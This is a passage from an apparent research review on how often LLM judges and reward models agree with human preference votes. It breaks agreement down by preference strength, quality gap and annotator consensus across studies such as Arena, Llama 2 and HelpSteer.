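Averaging did not help the other judges as much. Sonnet did not reliably match the voters' preference on 6 of the 23 pairs at any sample size Han and Kim tried, nor did Opus on 8 or Luna on 16. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, whereas Opus and Sonnet both ranked it fourth. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge cannot remove a consistent bias like this. Han and Kim had predicted that the judges' rankings would agree with the voters' even where single verdicts did not. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found a median of 0.67 where they had predicted more than 0.8.

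Averaging can reveal small differences between models when a judge's preferences are close to the voters', as Arena's automatic evaluation shows. Arena describes its AutoEval system as replacing human voters with a reward model trained on millions of votes. Arena trained the model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 later models. AutoEval picked the stronger of two models over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. On Arena's scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of votes. At that gap, a judge that always picked the stronger model would still disagree with almost half of the voters.

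### When every judge opposes the voter

Low agreement between one judge and one voter doesn't show which of them differs from other people. Han and Kim's finding, mentioned earlier, may offer a clue. Three judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite) all opposed the voter in 15.8% of the 2,351 battles in which all three picked a winner. If their disagreements with the voter were independent, the figure would be 3.5%.

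The same pattern appears in the 2023 Arena data, where Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with voters 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83%, with ties excluded. The two judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with the roughly 74% expected if their disagreements with voters had been independent.

Either unusual votes or a bias shared by the judges can explain this pattern equally well. The table shows two imaginary populations, one for each explanation, that closely match Han and Kim's figures. The "popular" response is the one most people would choose.

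| | How people vote | How each judge decides | Each judge opposes the voter | All three oppose the voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy voters** | The voter picks the less popular response in 25% of battles | Picks the less popular response 15% of the time, independently of the others | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| **Shared bias** | The voter always picks the popular response | In 25% of battles, a feature such as length leads it to the less popular response 85% of the time; in the rest it errs 15% of the time | 32.5% | 15.6% |

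If each judge disagreed with the voter independently of the others, all three would oppose the voter in only 3.4% of battles in both populations. The populations also match in every other respect that could be measured from these verdicts and votes, including how often exactly two judges oppose the voter, so no analysis of this data could tell them apart.

A second vote on the same battles could distinguish noise in the human votes from a bias shared by the judges. In battles where all three judges opposed the first voter, a second voter would side with the judges about 74% of the time if the voters are noisy, and never if the judges share a bias. Han and Kim's data contain about 370 such battles, so the test would need few new votes. It would be imperfect because an outside rater may not know what the original user wanted from the answer, and some differences in what people need would look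 like noise.

Han and Kim point to two results that suggest noisy votes contribute substantially. First, in an unplanned analysis, they found that the three judges jointly opposed the human vote less often when the two models were further apart in human votes. But a shared bias would probably produce this too. A modest bias mostly changes verdicts on close pairs, so the judges would err together less often as the gap grew.

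Over the 23 pairs of models on which voters had a significant preference, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which model was better. This is reasonable evidence against a large shared bias towards particular models, but weaker evidence against a bias towards a feature that both models sometimes have. If each model writes the longer answer half of the time, a bias towards length will produce many wrong verdicts, but they will largely cancel in the totals.

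Other results in the study suggest that the judges do share some bias relative to voters. All five gave lower average scores than voters did to the Mistral model, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and to the Alibaba model, by 3 to 19 points. Each comparison covers at least 870 battles, enough for random voting errors to average out. Voters ranked the Mistral model sixth of nine and the Alibaba model fifth, so the judges were not simply being more decisive than voters about obviously weak models. But these averages show only the net effect on two models, not how many of the 15.8% are due to bias.

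### Twelve judges and one voter

Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) reports a more extreme case, according to Han and Kim's summary. Twelve models judged 1,460 English-language battles from 2026, and when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. This is surprisingly low, because twelve judges ought to agree mainly on clear pairs, where people should also agree with one another.

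Suppose first that the twelve judges always choose the response most people would prefer. The ceiling on agreement in these battles is then 60.6%, and two voters would agree on only 52% to 61% of them. That would require many votes to be careless or to reflect personal tastes and purposes that no outside judge could know. The judges would then be agreeing because they can all detect a difference that matters little to voters.

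Now suppose that 80% of people prefer the same response in each of these battles. Agreement of only 60.6% would then mean that the judges unanimously chose the less popular response about 32% of the time. Language models learn from similar text and often from similar human ratings, so the twelve judges' opinions may be far from independent. In that case, their unanimity is poor evidence of a wide margin.

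Self-preference, the main subject of Arena's study, can explain little of this directly. At most two of the twelve judges wrote the responses in any battle, and if each favoured its own, the verdict would not be unanimous. A preference for responses by related models could explain somewhat more. The figure also depends on how Arena treated battles that users called a draw, which Han and Kim do not report. If 30% of the unanimous battles were draws and Arena counted them as disagreements, users who picked a winner agreed with the judges about 87% of the time, which would leave much less disagreement to explain.

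Arena's reward model is some evidence that noisy votes are not the whole explanation. According to Arena, it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do as judges. It scores each response without information about the voter, so it has the same ceiling as any judge that gives every voter the same verdict. Those three judges must therefore be below the ceiling by at least the difference in accuracy. If the 8–10% is relative, and the judges agree with voters about 65% of the time, that difference is five to six and a half percentage points.

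This shortfall is in predicting what Arena's users choose, which isn't always the more accurate answer. The reward model was trained on those users' votes and may have learned to favor formatting or length in ways that a general-purpose judge is right to ignore. Arena also says that language-model judges struggle most when both models are strong and neither response is clearly better, but it reports the accuracy advantage only as an overall figure, not by the gap in strength between the models.

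## Agreement by how strongly a rater preferred one response

In several datasets, the person who picks the better response also grades how strongly they prefer it, for example as "slightly better" or "much better". Unlike the gap in strength between two models, these grades show which pairs of their responses the rater considered close. Researchers can then calculate a judge's agreement with people separately for each grade.

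*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used an early version of this design, in which labelers compared two summaries and stated their confidence. Labelers and researchers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, excluding those on which either was indifferent. Low-confidence labels were more than guesses, since including them improved a reward model, though less than high-confidence labels did.

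The best-known results by preference strength are for reward models, which are trained on human votes. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given only instructions and the two responses. It has not been trained on the annotators' votes, so its agreement with them may fall differently as preferences weaken.

### Llama 2's reward models

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLAMA 2* how Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches to train a chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, had to choose between responses from two versions of the model, and then graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about safety. Meta trained a reward model for each and tested both on comparisons held out from every batch.

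The table gives each reward model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which it gave the higher score to the annotator's choice.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs | Helpfulness model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Better | 67.5% | 57.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
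| Slightly better | 60.9% | 53.8% | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 52.2% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| **All pairs** | 63.2% | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.8% |

Accuracy falls at every step, and in the lowest grade neither model does much better than chance. The overall figures are nearer the bottom of the table than the top because most pairs were closely matched. The 64.5% average on the safety pairs is possible only if at least 56% of them were in the two lowest grades. Touvron and colleagues also found that the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose steeply over the 14 batches, as the chat model improved and both responses were more often good. A reward model's overall accuracy could therefore fall from one batch to the next even if the reward model got no worse.

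The 94.3% for safety is partly a result of how Meta prepared the data. Annotators also marked which responses were safe, and Meta removed every example in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In 18% of the safety data, only the preferred response was safe, and the Safety model was right on 94.3% of these pairs. It was right on 56.9% of pairs where both responses were safe and 59.9% where both were unsafe. The matching 94.3% figures suggest that most of the "significantly better" pairs contained one unsafe response. If so, Meta had already removed many of the votes that the model would have got wrong.

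A better judge can show a steeper fall. On the helpfulness pairs, the Helpfulness model's accuracy fell 26 points between the top grade and the bottom, while the Safety model's fell only 12 because it started lower. Both models were scored against the same votes. The Helpfulness model matched 80.7% of the "significantly better" votes, so the highest achievable accuracy there was at least 80.7%, and the Safety model's own errors must account for at least 16 points of its shortfall from perfect agreement.

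Human disagreement may explain some or all of the fall. If a judge's errors are independent of the voters' errors, human disagreement shrinks every judge's lead over chance by the same factor. On the safety pairs, the Helpfulness model's lead was between 85% and 90% of the Safety model's in all four grades. Human disagreement alone would produce such a steady ratio, but so would two models that both made more errors on close pairs, in the same proportion. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators also agreed with one another more on distinct responses than on similar ones, but they give no figures by grade, so it is unknown how much of the fall comes from human disagreement.

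Training with the grades made little difference on the closest pairs. Meta changed the Helpfulness model's training objective to require a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the annotator's preference was stronger. The larger of two settings raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on "negligibly better" pairs went from 54.5% to 54.3%.

### Prompted judges

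Touvron and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers. It agreed with annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. They did not break these figures down by grade, so Llama 2 does not show how a prompted judge's agreement falls as the preference weakens.

On the helpfulness pairs, GPT-4 beat chance by about two thirds as much as the Helpfulness model did. If that proportion held in every grade, GPT-4 would have scored roughly 70% on "significantly better" pairs and 53% on "negligibly better" ones. The proportion may not have held, since GPT-4 wasn't trained on the judgments of Meta's annotators and could have differed from them in other ways.

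Figures for a prompted judge at a single level of preference strength are hard to find, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes one. Participants compared answers with and without personal information about them. GPT-5.2, which could also read that information, agreed with participants on only 58.1% of the 291 pairs with a "much better" vote. Always choosing the answer without personal information would have matched their votes on 55.0%.

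Disagreement among people doesn't explain this low score. A model that learned from other participants' votes how to weigh features such as length, headings and relevance reached 72.8% on the same pairs, so a judge could probably have scored at least that high. GPT-5.2 scored about 15 points lower, and its errors tended to favour the personalised answer. When the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders, it chose that answer in 67.2% of comparisons, whereas participants chose it in 45.0%. A judge with a consistent bias can therefore do badly even where people say the difference is large.

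The study does not show how much worse GPT-5.2 would have done on weaker preferences. The researchers left out the "slightly better" votes, which made up 57% of votes that favoured an answer, because participants repeated them less reliably. In the three-day repeat test, participants preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few repeats, this difference could easily be due to chance.

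### When one person supplies both the vote and the grade

A more basic problem is that the same person gives the grade and the vote at the same moment. A rater who barely sees a difference will choose "slightly better", and is also more likely than usual to pick the response they would reject on another day. Grouping pairs by grade therefore puts the least reliable votes in the lowest group, and a judge's agreement will be low there even if the responses are no closer in quality than those in other groups.

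Thurstone's model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that every pair in a dataset has the same margin, and that 69% of people would pick the better response in each pair. Raters' impressions of the difference fluctuate as the model describes, and each rater grades the strength of their preference by how large the difference seems at the time. The judge always picks the better response.

| First rater's grade | Share of votes | Judge agrees with the first rater | Second rater agrees with the first rater | Judge agrees with the second rater |
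|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 7% | 91% | 66% | 69% |
| Better | 30% | 80% | 61% | 69% |
| Slightly better | 28% | 68% | 57% | 69% |
| Negligibly better | 34% | 56% | 52% | 69% |

(These figures put the margin at half a standard deviation of the raters' impressions, and the boundaries between grades at half, one and two standard deviations.)

The judge's agreement with the first rater falls from 91% to 56%, much like the Safety model's fall from 94% to 55% on its own test set, even though all the pairs here are equally close and the judge makes no mistakes. Llama 2's pairs surely differed in quality gap, since some contained one unsafe response and others two good ones. But a curve of this shape does not show how much the gaps differed, or how much of the fall is due to the judge.

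Sorting human-human agreement by one of the two raters' grades causes the same problem. In the example, agreement falls from 66% to 52%, although the second rater is equally reliable on every pair. It would also fall if the first rater judged the pairs again. The higher repeat rate for "much better" votes in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore would not prove that those pairs had wider margins, even with a larger sample.

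A second, independent rater lets the researcher separate the grade from the vote. The researcher sorts pairs by the first rater's grade, then measures how often the judge agrees with the second rater's vote. In the example, this agreement is 69% at every grade, which correctly shows that the grades carry no information about the pairs. If it were lower for pairs the first rater called close, then the judge would also have more trouble matching another person's vote on those pairs. The researcher could also estimate the agreement ceiling from how often the two raters agree at each grade.

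A second measure from the same person is less useful. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5 before comparing them. Their graded preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in rating. However, the same annotators gave both in the same task, so anyone who overlooked a mistake in one response would probably have overrated that response in both the rating and the comparison.

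### Datasets with several graded votes

For most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people independently rated one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. The raw votes had a weighted kappa of 0.489. This version of kappa penalises disagreements between opposite strong preferences far more than disagreements between neighbouring grades.

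After filtering, kappa rose to 0.878. Wang and colleagues scored the votes from −3 to 3, with no zero, and kept the three most similar votes on each pair. They removed the pair if those three votes were more than two points apart. Otherwise they averaged the three, rounded to a whole number and excluded the pair from training if the result was zero.

These rules remove every disagreement about which response is better. Three votes that favour different responses can be within two points of one another only if all three are "slightly better" votes. Their average is then plus or minus one third, which rounds to zero. In every remaining pair, all the retained votes favour the same response, so human-human agreement is 100% in every grade by construction. The filtered data therefore cannot show how disagreement changes with the strength of the preference.

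*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same procedure for 40,476 pairs but kept those that averaged zero in the published data. Annotators from one company, who judged general, scientific and coding questions, most often agreed on "better". For multilingual questions, which a different company handled, the most common result was an average of zero. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual questions may have been easier for both models. Either way, "slightly better" may not represent the same quality gap throughout the dataset.

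Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used HelpSteer3 to test whether one person's vote is easier to predict when other people's preferences are stronger. They set aside one annotator's vote so that it would not affect the measure of strength. If the other votes all favoured the same response, they averaged the strength of those votes and checked whether the annotator agreed. In a sample of 2,467 pairs, agreement was 96.35% when the average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% when it was higher.

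The 100% follows from the filter. A dissenting vote could survive only if all three votes said "slightly better", which puts the average strength of the other two votes at exactly 1. The filter also removed many dissenting votes that would have lowered the 96.35%. Khorasani and colleagues caution that their result applies only where the remaining annotators agree and does not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. Measuring how much more people agree when preferences are strong would require unfiltered votes.

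*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and the original HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people who could call a tie or prefer one response slightly or significantly. Agreement between them was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response separately, so *Diverging Preferences* treated a one-point difference between ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

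Even when one annotator significantly prefers a response, others often do not. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first response and another significantly preferred the second. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of disagreements by hand and attributed most to differences in taste or unclear requests rather than annotators' mistakes. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

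If only one annotator had rated each of these divided pairs, as in Llama 2's main dataset, the label could have been "significantly better" for either response, depending on the annotator. An AI judge that chose the other response would then have lost accuracy in the top grade. MultiPref has four votes per pair, which allows a fairer test that takes the grade from three annotators and compares the judge's choice with the fourth annotator's vote.

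## Agreement by a separately measured quality gap

When the same person gives both the vote and the grade, mistaken votes tend to come with small margins. A gold score, the separate quality score that a study treats as its reference, avoids this. It may come from experts, a stronger model or an answer key. A pair's margin is then the difference between the two responses' gold scores, which doesn't depend on which response a voter later prefers.

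The cleanest design would sort pairs by the gap in their gold scores and then check the judge's choices against new human votes. Most studies take a shortcut and also use the gold scores to decide the winner, counting the judge as right when it chooses the higher-scoring response. The resulting accuracy measures agreement with people only if people gave the scores.

The shortcut also brings back part of the old problem. Suppose experts rate responses from 1 to 5, each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and true gaps of every size are equally common. When two ratings differ by one point, the higher-rated response is better 76% of the time. At two points it is 92%, and at three 98%. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore still agree with the ratings less often on close pairs. Only a reference without error, such as a checked answer to a mathematics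 problem, removes this effect.

### A model's scores as the reference

Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows the clearest rise in accuracy as the quality gap widens. The judge scored each response separately, which left most pairs tied. The study covers 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with five responses each. Four responses come from Llama models of similar quality, including two from an identical setup, and the fifth is deliberately bad. Every response has a reference score between 0 and 1.

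Landesberg compared separate scoring with direct choice on 7,000 pairs. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of them, and direct choices tied on 3.9%. Among pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, the share of direct choices that matched the reference rose steadily from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. These pairs are atypical because a pair with a wide gap is included only if separate scoring missed a large difference.

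In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed a small public sample of the same data and found that ties also depend on the gap. Each of the 49 pairs in the table consists of two responses to the same prompt, which a judge had scored separately.

| Pair | Pairs | Tied | Correct when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the same setup | 14 | 12 | 0 of 2 |
| Same model, different instructions | 15 | 9 | 4 of 6 |
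| Ordinary response and deliberately bad one | 20 | 2 | 18 of 18 |

With ties dropped, the judge's accuracy was 85%, but 18 of its 22 correct verdicts were on pairs that included a deliberately bad response. On the other pairs, it was right 4 times out of 8.

None of these figures measures agreement with people. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes. That paper names GPT-5 as the source of the scores, and the later paper names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge. If both are correct, the rise from 66.3% to 94.1% is in how often GPT-5's direct choices match its own separate scores.

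GPT-5 probably did not produce the judge's separate scores, though. According to Sood, the documentation of the public sample attributes them to GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model. Two results in Landesberg's paper also suggest this. In a test on 40 prompts, GPT-5's separate scores captured 79.8% of the possible gain from choosing the best of four responses, while the judge in the main analysis captured 21.0%. GPT-4.1-nano's correlations with scores from GPT-5.2 were also almost the same as the main judge's correlations.

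The separate scores therefore probably came from GPT-4.1-nano. If GPT-5 made the direct choices, as the paper states, some of the drop in ties came from using a stronger judge. That weakens the earlier conclusion that most of the ties came from the scoring scale.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over all responses. In Landesberg's main data, this correlation is 0.47. It falls to 0.27 when each prompt's average score is subtracted, which leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

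The first figure is higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge can track those differences and still pick the worse of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to one question have reference scores of 90 and 85, and the judge gives them 80 and 85. Two answers to a harder question have reference scores of 40 and 35, and the judge gives them 30 and 35. The correlation over the four answers is 0.98, but the judge prefers the worse answer to each question.

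Differences between prompts make up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is then

r(overall) = r(between prompts) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within prompts) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts received good answers, which doesn't help a judge choose between two answers to the same prompt.

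Pairs with a clear quality gap also inflate the usual measures. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad responses, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at separating the similar responses. Agreement on pairs without ties rose from 67.6% to 88.2% because the judge was right on 98.2% of the added pairs.

The within-prompt correlation matters for best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg measures success by the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

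share captured = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best response − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. With four responses per prompt, the judge captured 21.0%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. In a smaller sample, at least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts, so the choice between them was random.

In the idealised case where the judge's scores and the reference scores both follow a bell curve and have no ties, the share captured equals the within-prompt correlation, r. A response one standard deviation above average on the judge's scale is then, on average, r standard deviations above average on the reference scale, so picking the response the judge scores highest yields r times the gain from picking the true best. This predicts a share of 27% here. The actual share is lower, which Landesberg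 attributes mainly to ties.

On a sample of about 500 prompts, four of five other judges captured more of the possible gain than the main judge had:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
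| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5.2 may lead partly because the reference scores came from GPT-5, a related model. But disagreement with GPT-5 doesn't fully explain the weaker judges' low figures, since on 512 mathematics problems with known answers, a judge's scores captured only about 30% of the possible gain.

Direct comparison did not reliably improve selection. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain when it compared every pair among four responses, and 26.2% when it scored each response separately. For GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, but they suggest that fewer ties do not necessarily mean better choices.

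### Human ratings and grades

Human scores come closer to measuring agreement with people, and Brocai and Becker also use them to study rankings of texts. In *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and a third settled their differences. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, then chose between two pieces whose ratings differed by one to four points.

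| Difference in rating | Pairs | Accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% | 55% |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% | 65% |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2% | 69% |

The last column uses Thurstone's model and assumes that the judge's impressions vary by the same amount at every gap. The first three rows fit the model reasonably well, but accuracy drops in the fourth instead of rising further. That row has only 53 pairs and a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance could account for the drop. The four groups contain 675 pairs, although the paper gives a total of 1,037 and does not explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge discriminates best at a gap of two points, but the figures for two and three points are too close to support this.

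The low accuracy matters more than the shape of the curve. A four-point gap means that experts gave one text the lowest rating and the other the highest, yet the judge chose correctly only slightly more often than chance. Even if each expert rating were off by one point, a perfect judge would be right almost every time. The judge's ratings of single texts were also nearly unrelated to the experts' ratings. Its curve is fairly flat because it missed most of what the experts valued, even in pairs with a large quality gap.

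In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used passages that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. For each query, they sorted the passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, then asked four small open-weight models to choose between passages from different classes. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick one passage each time. If the choice changed with the order, the researchers counted the result as a tie.

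These ties became more common as the grades came closer. Even between the best and the unacceptable passages, the models' choices changed in nearly a third of cases. Over all pairs, the rate was between 30% and 45%. (The paper prints 23.8% for one model, but the model's other results imply 29.8%.)

How the researchers count those changes makes an enormous difference. On the 2019 data, the Qwen model was right in both orders on 51% of pairs, changed its choice on 45% and was wrong in both orders on 4%:

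| Treatment of changed choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 93% |
| Score each order separately | 73% |
| Count the pair as a miss | 51% |

Across all four models and both years of data, accuracy was about 72% to 77% when each pair was judged in a single order, and 85% to 93% after excluding pairs where the model's choice changed with the order. Most errors came from these order-dependent choices, and the models rarely preferred the less relevant passage in both orders. Excluding those pairs therefore removes much of the effect of a narrow gap. Yu and colleagues do not report accuracy for each combination of grades, so their results show that ties increase on close pairs but not how far accuracy falls.

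### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

Mathematics problems provide a reference without noise, because each final answer is either right or wrong. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used such problems to test judges that are now much weaker than the best available models. Each judge read two worked solutions and had to say whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct.

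Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict on 78% of pairs for school-level word problems, 66% for multiple-choice algebra and 72% for competition mathematics. Each pair had exactly one correct answer, so human disagreement played no part in the errors.

Every such pair has the same margin in correctness, but the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which models had written the answers. For each pair of models, Stephan and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy with how much better the model with the correct answer was at the same set of problems. This gap in ability explained more than 78% of the variation in accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when a much stronger model had the correct answer. When the weaker model had it, judges were often right less than 20% of the time.

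This suggests that judges partly identify the stronger model and favour its responses, which would also help explain why agreement on MT-Bench rose with the difference in win rates.

Stephan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from the wording of the solutions or the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The classifiers predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts correctly without checking any mathematics. Style therefore carries a good deal of information about the verdict, although a classifier could achieve part of that accuracy by always guessing the most common verdict.

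Another possible explanation is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the strong model, without recognising anything about who wrote the solutions. A problem that a strong model fails and a weaker one solves probably contains a trap, and a judge about as capable as the strong model may fall into it too. Giving the judge the same solutions rewritten in a uniform style would help to separate the two explanations. Accuracy below 20% doesn't mean that the judge chose the wrong answer in all the remaining cases, because it could have called both solutions correct or both incorrect.

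The judges were more useful for comparing models than for choosing answers. All the large judges selected more answers from the better model in every pair. But when Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B chose an answer to each problem, the results were on average only 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points better, respectively, than using the better model alone.

### Quality gaps made to order

Researchers can also set the quality gap in advance. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate, by varying how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance the instructions asked for. Each document's level comes from its instructions, not from a score of the document itself, so some "good" documents may be better than their "excellent" counterparts.

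GPT-5.4 preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. The researchers wanted the choice to be hard, so they rejected other ways of creating the levels, such as using models of different sizes, partly because the comparisons might have been too easy. Those methods had produced agreement of up to 90%. Because the researchers set the gap partly by how often a judge could detect it, these two figures are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 judges.

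Practising lawyers, who are a better point of comparison, chose the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons, including those with the wider gap between excellent and intermediate. A lawyer matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, although the lawyers usually read different versions of the documents. GPT-5.4 was thus about as good as a single lawyer at recovering the intended order, so its errors on these pairs are not evidence of a weakness specific to AI judges.

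A judge and people can be similarly accurate against the reference and still disagree with each other. For each task, Yang and colleagues ranked the three levels once from the lawyers' choices and once from GPT-5.4's. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.375. With three items, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so small differences could explain some of the disagreement. But the rankings from the lawyers' combined votes had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, so GPT-5.4 departed from an order that the lawyers recovered well.

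Length also complicates the results, because the higher-level documents were usually longer. In 300 extra comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-level document to reverse which document was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. Without that part, the higher level would win about 56% of the time. It may be wrong to remove it all, though, since a more thorough legal document often has to be longer.

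*SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, objects that the instructions changed every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. Two real answers may be close overall because each is better in a different way, and people may then disagree about which is better because they value different things. Quality levels that rise or fall in every respect don't include this kind of close pair.

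### Comparing the lowest figures

The lowest accuracies in these studies range from below 20% to 67%.

| Study | Reference | Lowest group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg | GPT-5's scores | Smallest gaps, among pairs that separate scoring had tied | 66.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Experts' ratings | One point apart | 55.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions to the writing model | Good and intermediate | 67% |
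| Stephan and colleagues | Correct final answers | Only the weaker model is right | Often below 20% |

The first three come from choices between two responses, where guessing gives 50%. In the mathematics study, the judge had four possible verdicts, so guessing gives 25%. The lowest group in that study consists of pairs on which the stronger model was wrong, not pairs with a narrow gap.

Even the first three have no common scale. One point between two experts' ratings of a story cannot be converted into a difference between GPT-5's scores, or into the difference between two sets of instructions. The width of the lowest group also affects measured agreement. Under Thurstone's model, a judge that is right 75% of the time at a gap of ten points would be right 63% of the time at five points and 53% at one. A researcher could therefore bring the lowest figure close to 50% for almost any judge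 by narrowing the lowest group.

The judges also range from Qwen3-14B to GPT-5.4, and the references contain different amounts of error. The average of 66.3%, 55.1% and 67%, about 63%, doesn't apply to any particular judge, gap or group of people. A fair comparison would require running the judges on the same pairs, sorting those pairs by the same gold score and checking every verdict against the same human votes.

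## Agreement by how far people agree with one another

When several people label the same item, researchers can group items by how much the labels agree and compare the judge with people at each level of agreement. A judge that errs only where people are divided may be doing no worse than another person would, but human disagreement can't explain errors on items where everyone agrees.

### Unanimous and contested items

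Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, sorted several datasets this way. One was MNLI, in which five people read two sentences and said whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the most common human label. These are the results for the part of the dataset called "matched":

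| People choosing the most common label | Share of items | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Four | 25% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Three | 16% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| **All items** | 100% | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The judge is 11 points behind people on unanimous items and draws level with them only on the most contested ones. This gap doesn't show in Krippendorff's alpha over all items, which corrects for chance. The judge's alpha with the human majority is 0.72 and the people's alpha with one another is 0.70, so by this measure the judge seems as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors are visible on unanimous items but hidden on contested ones. They argue that a judge that really approximated the majority would match it almost every time when everyone agrees.

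They illustrate the point with a labeller that chooses at random. Suppose two people each give every item one of two labels. When the people disagree, the random labeller matches exactly one of them, so it agrees with them half the time on average. When they agree, it matches both of them half the time. If they disagree on more than half of the items, the random labeller therefore agrees with them more often, on average, than they agree with each other.

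The same researchers also sorted MT-Bench votes for three pairs of models, using only answers with at least three human votes and counting ties as a verdict. Each pair had 36 to 52 comparisons, and the smallest group had 11. "Contested" here means 60% to 80% of the votes went to the same verdict.

| Models compared | GPT-4 matches a unanimous verdict | GPT-4 matches a contested majority |
|---|---|---|
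| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 22 of 26 (85%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| **Total** | 40 of 51 (78%) | 39 of 59 (66%) |

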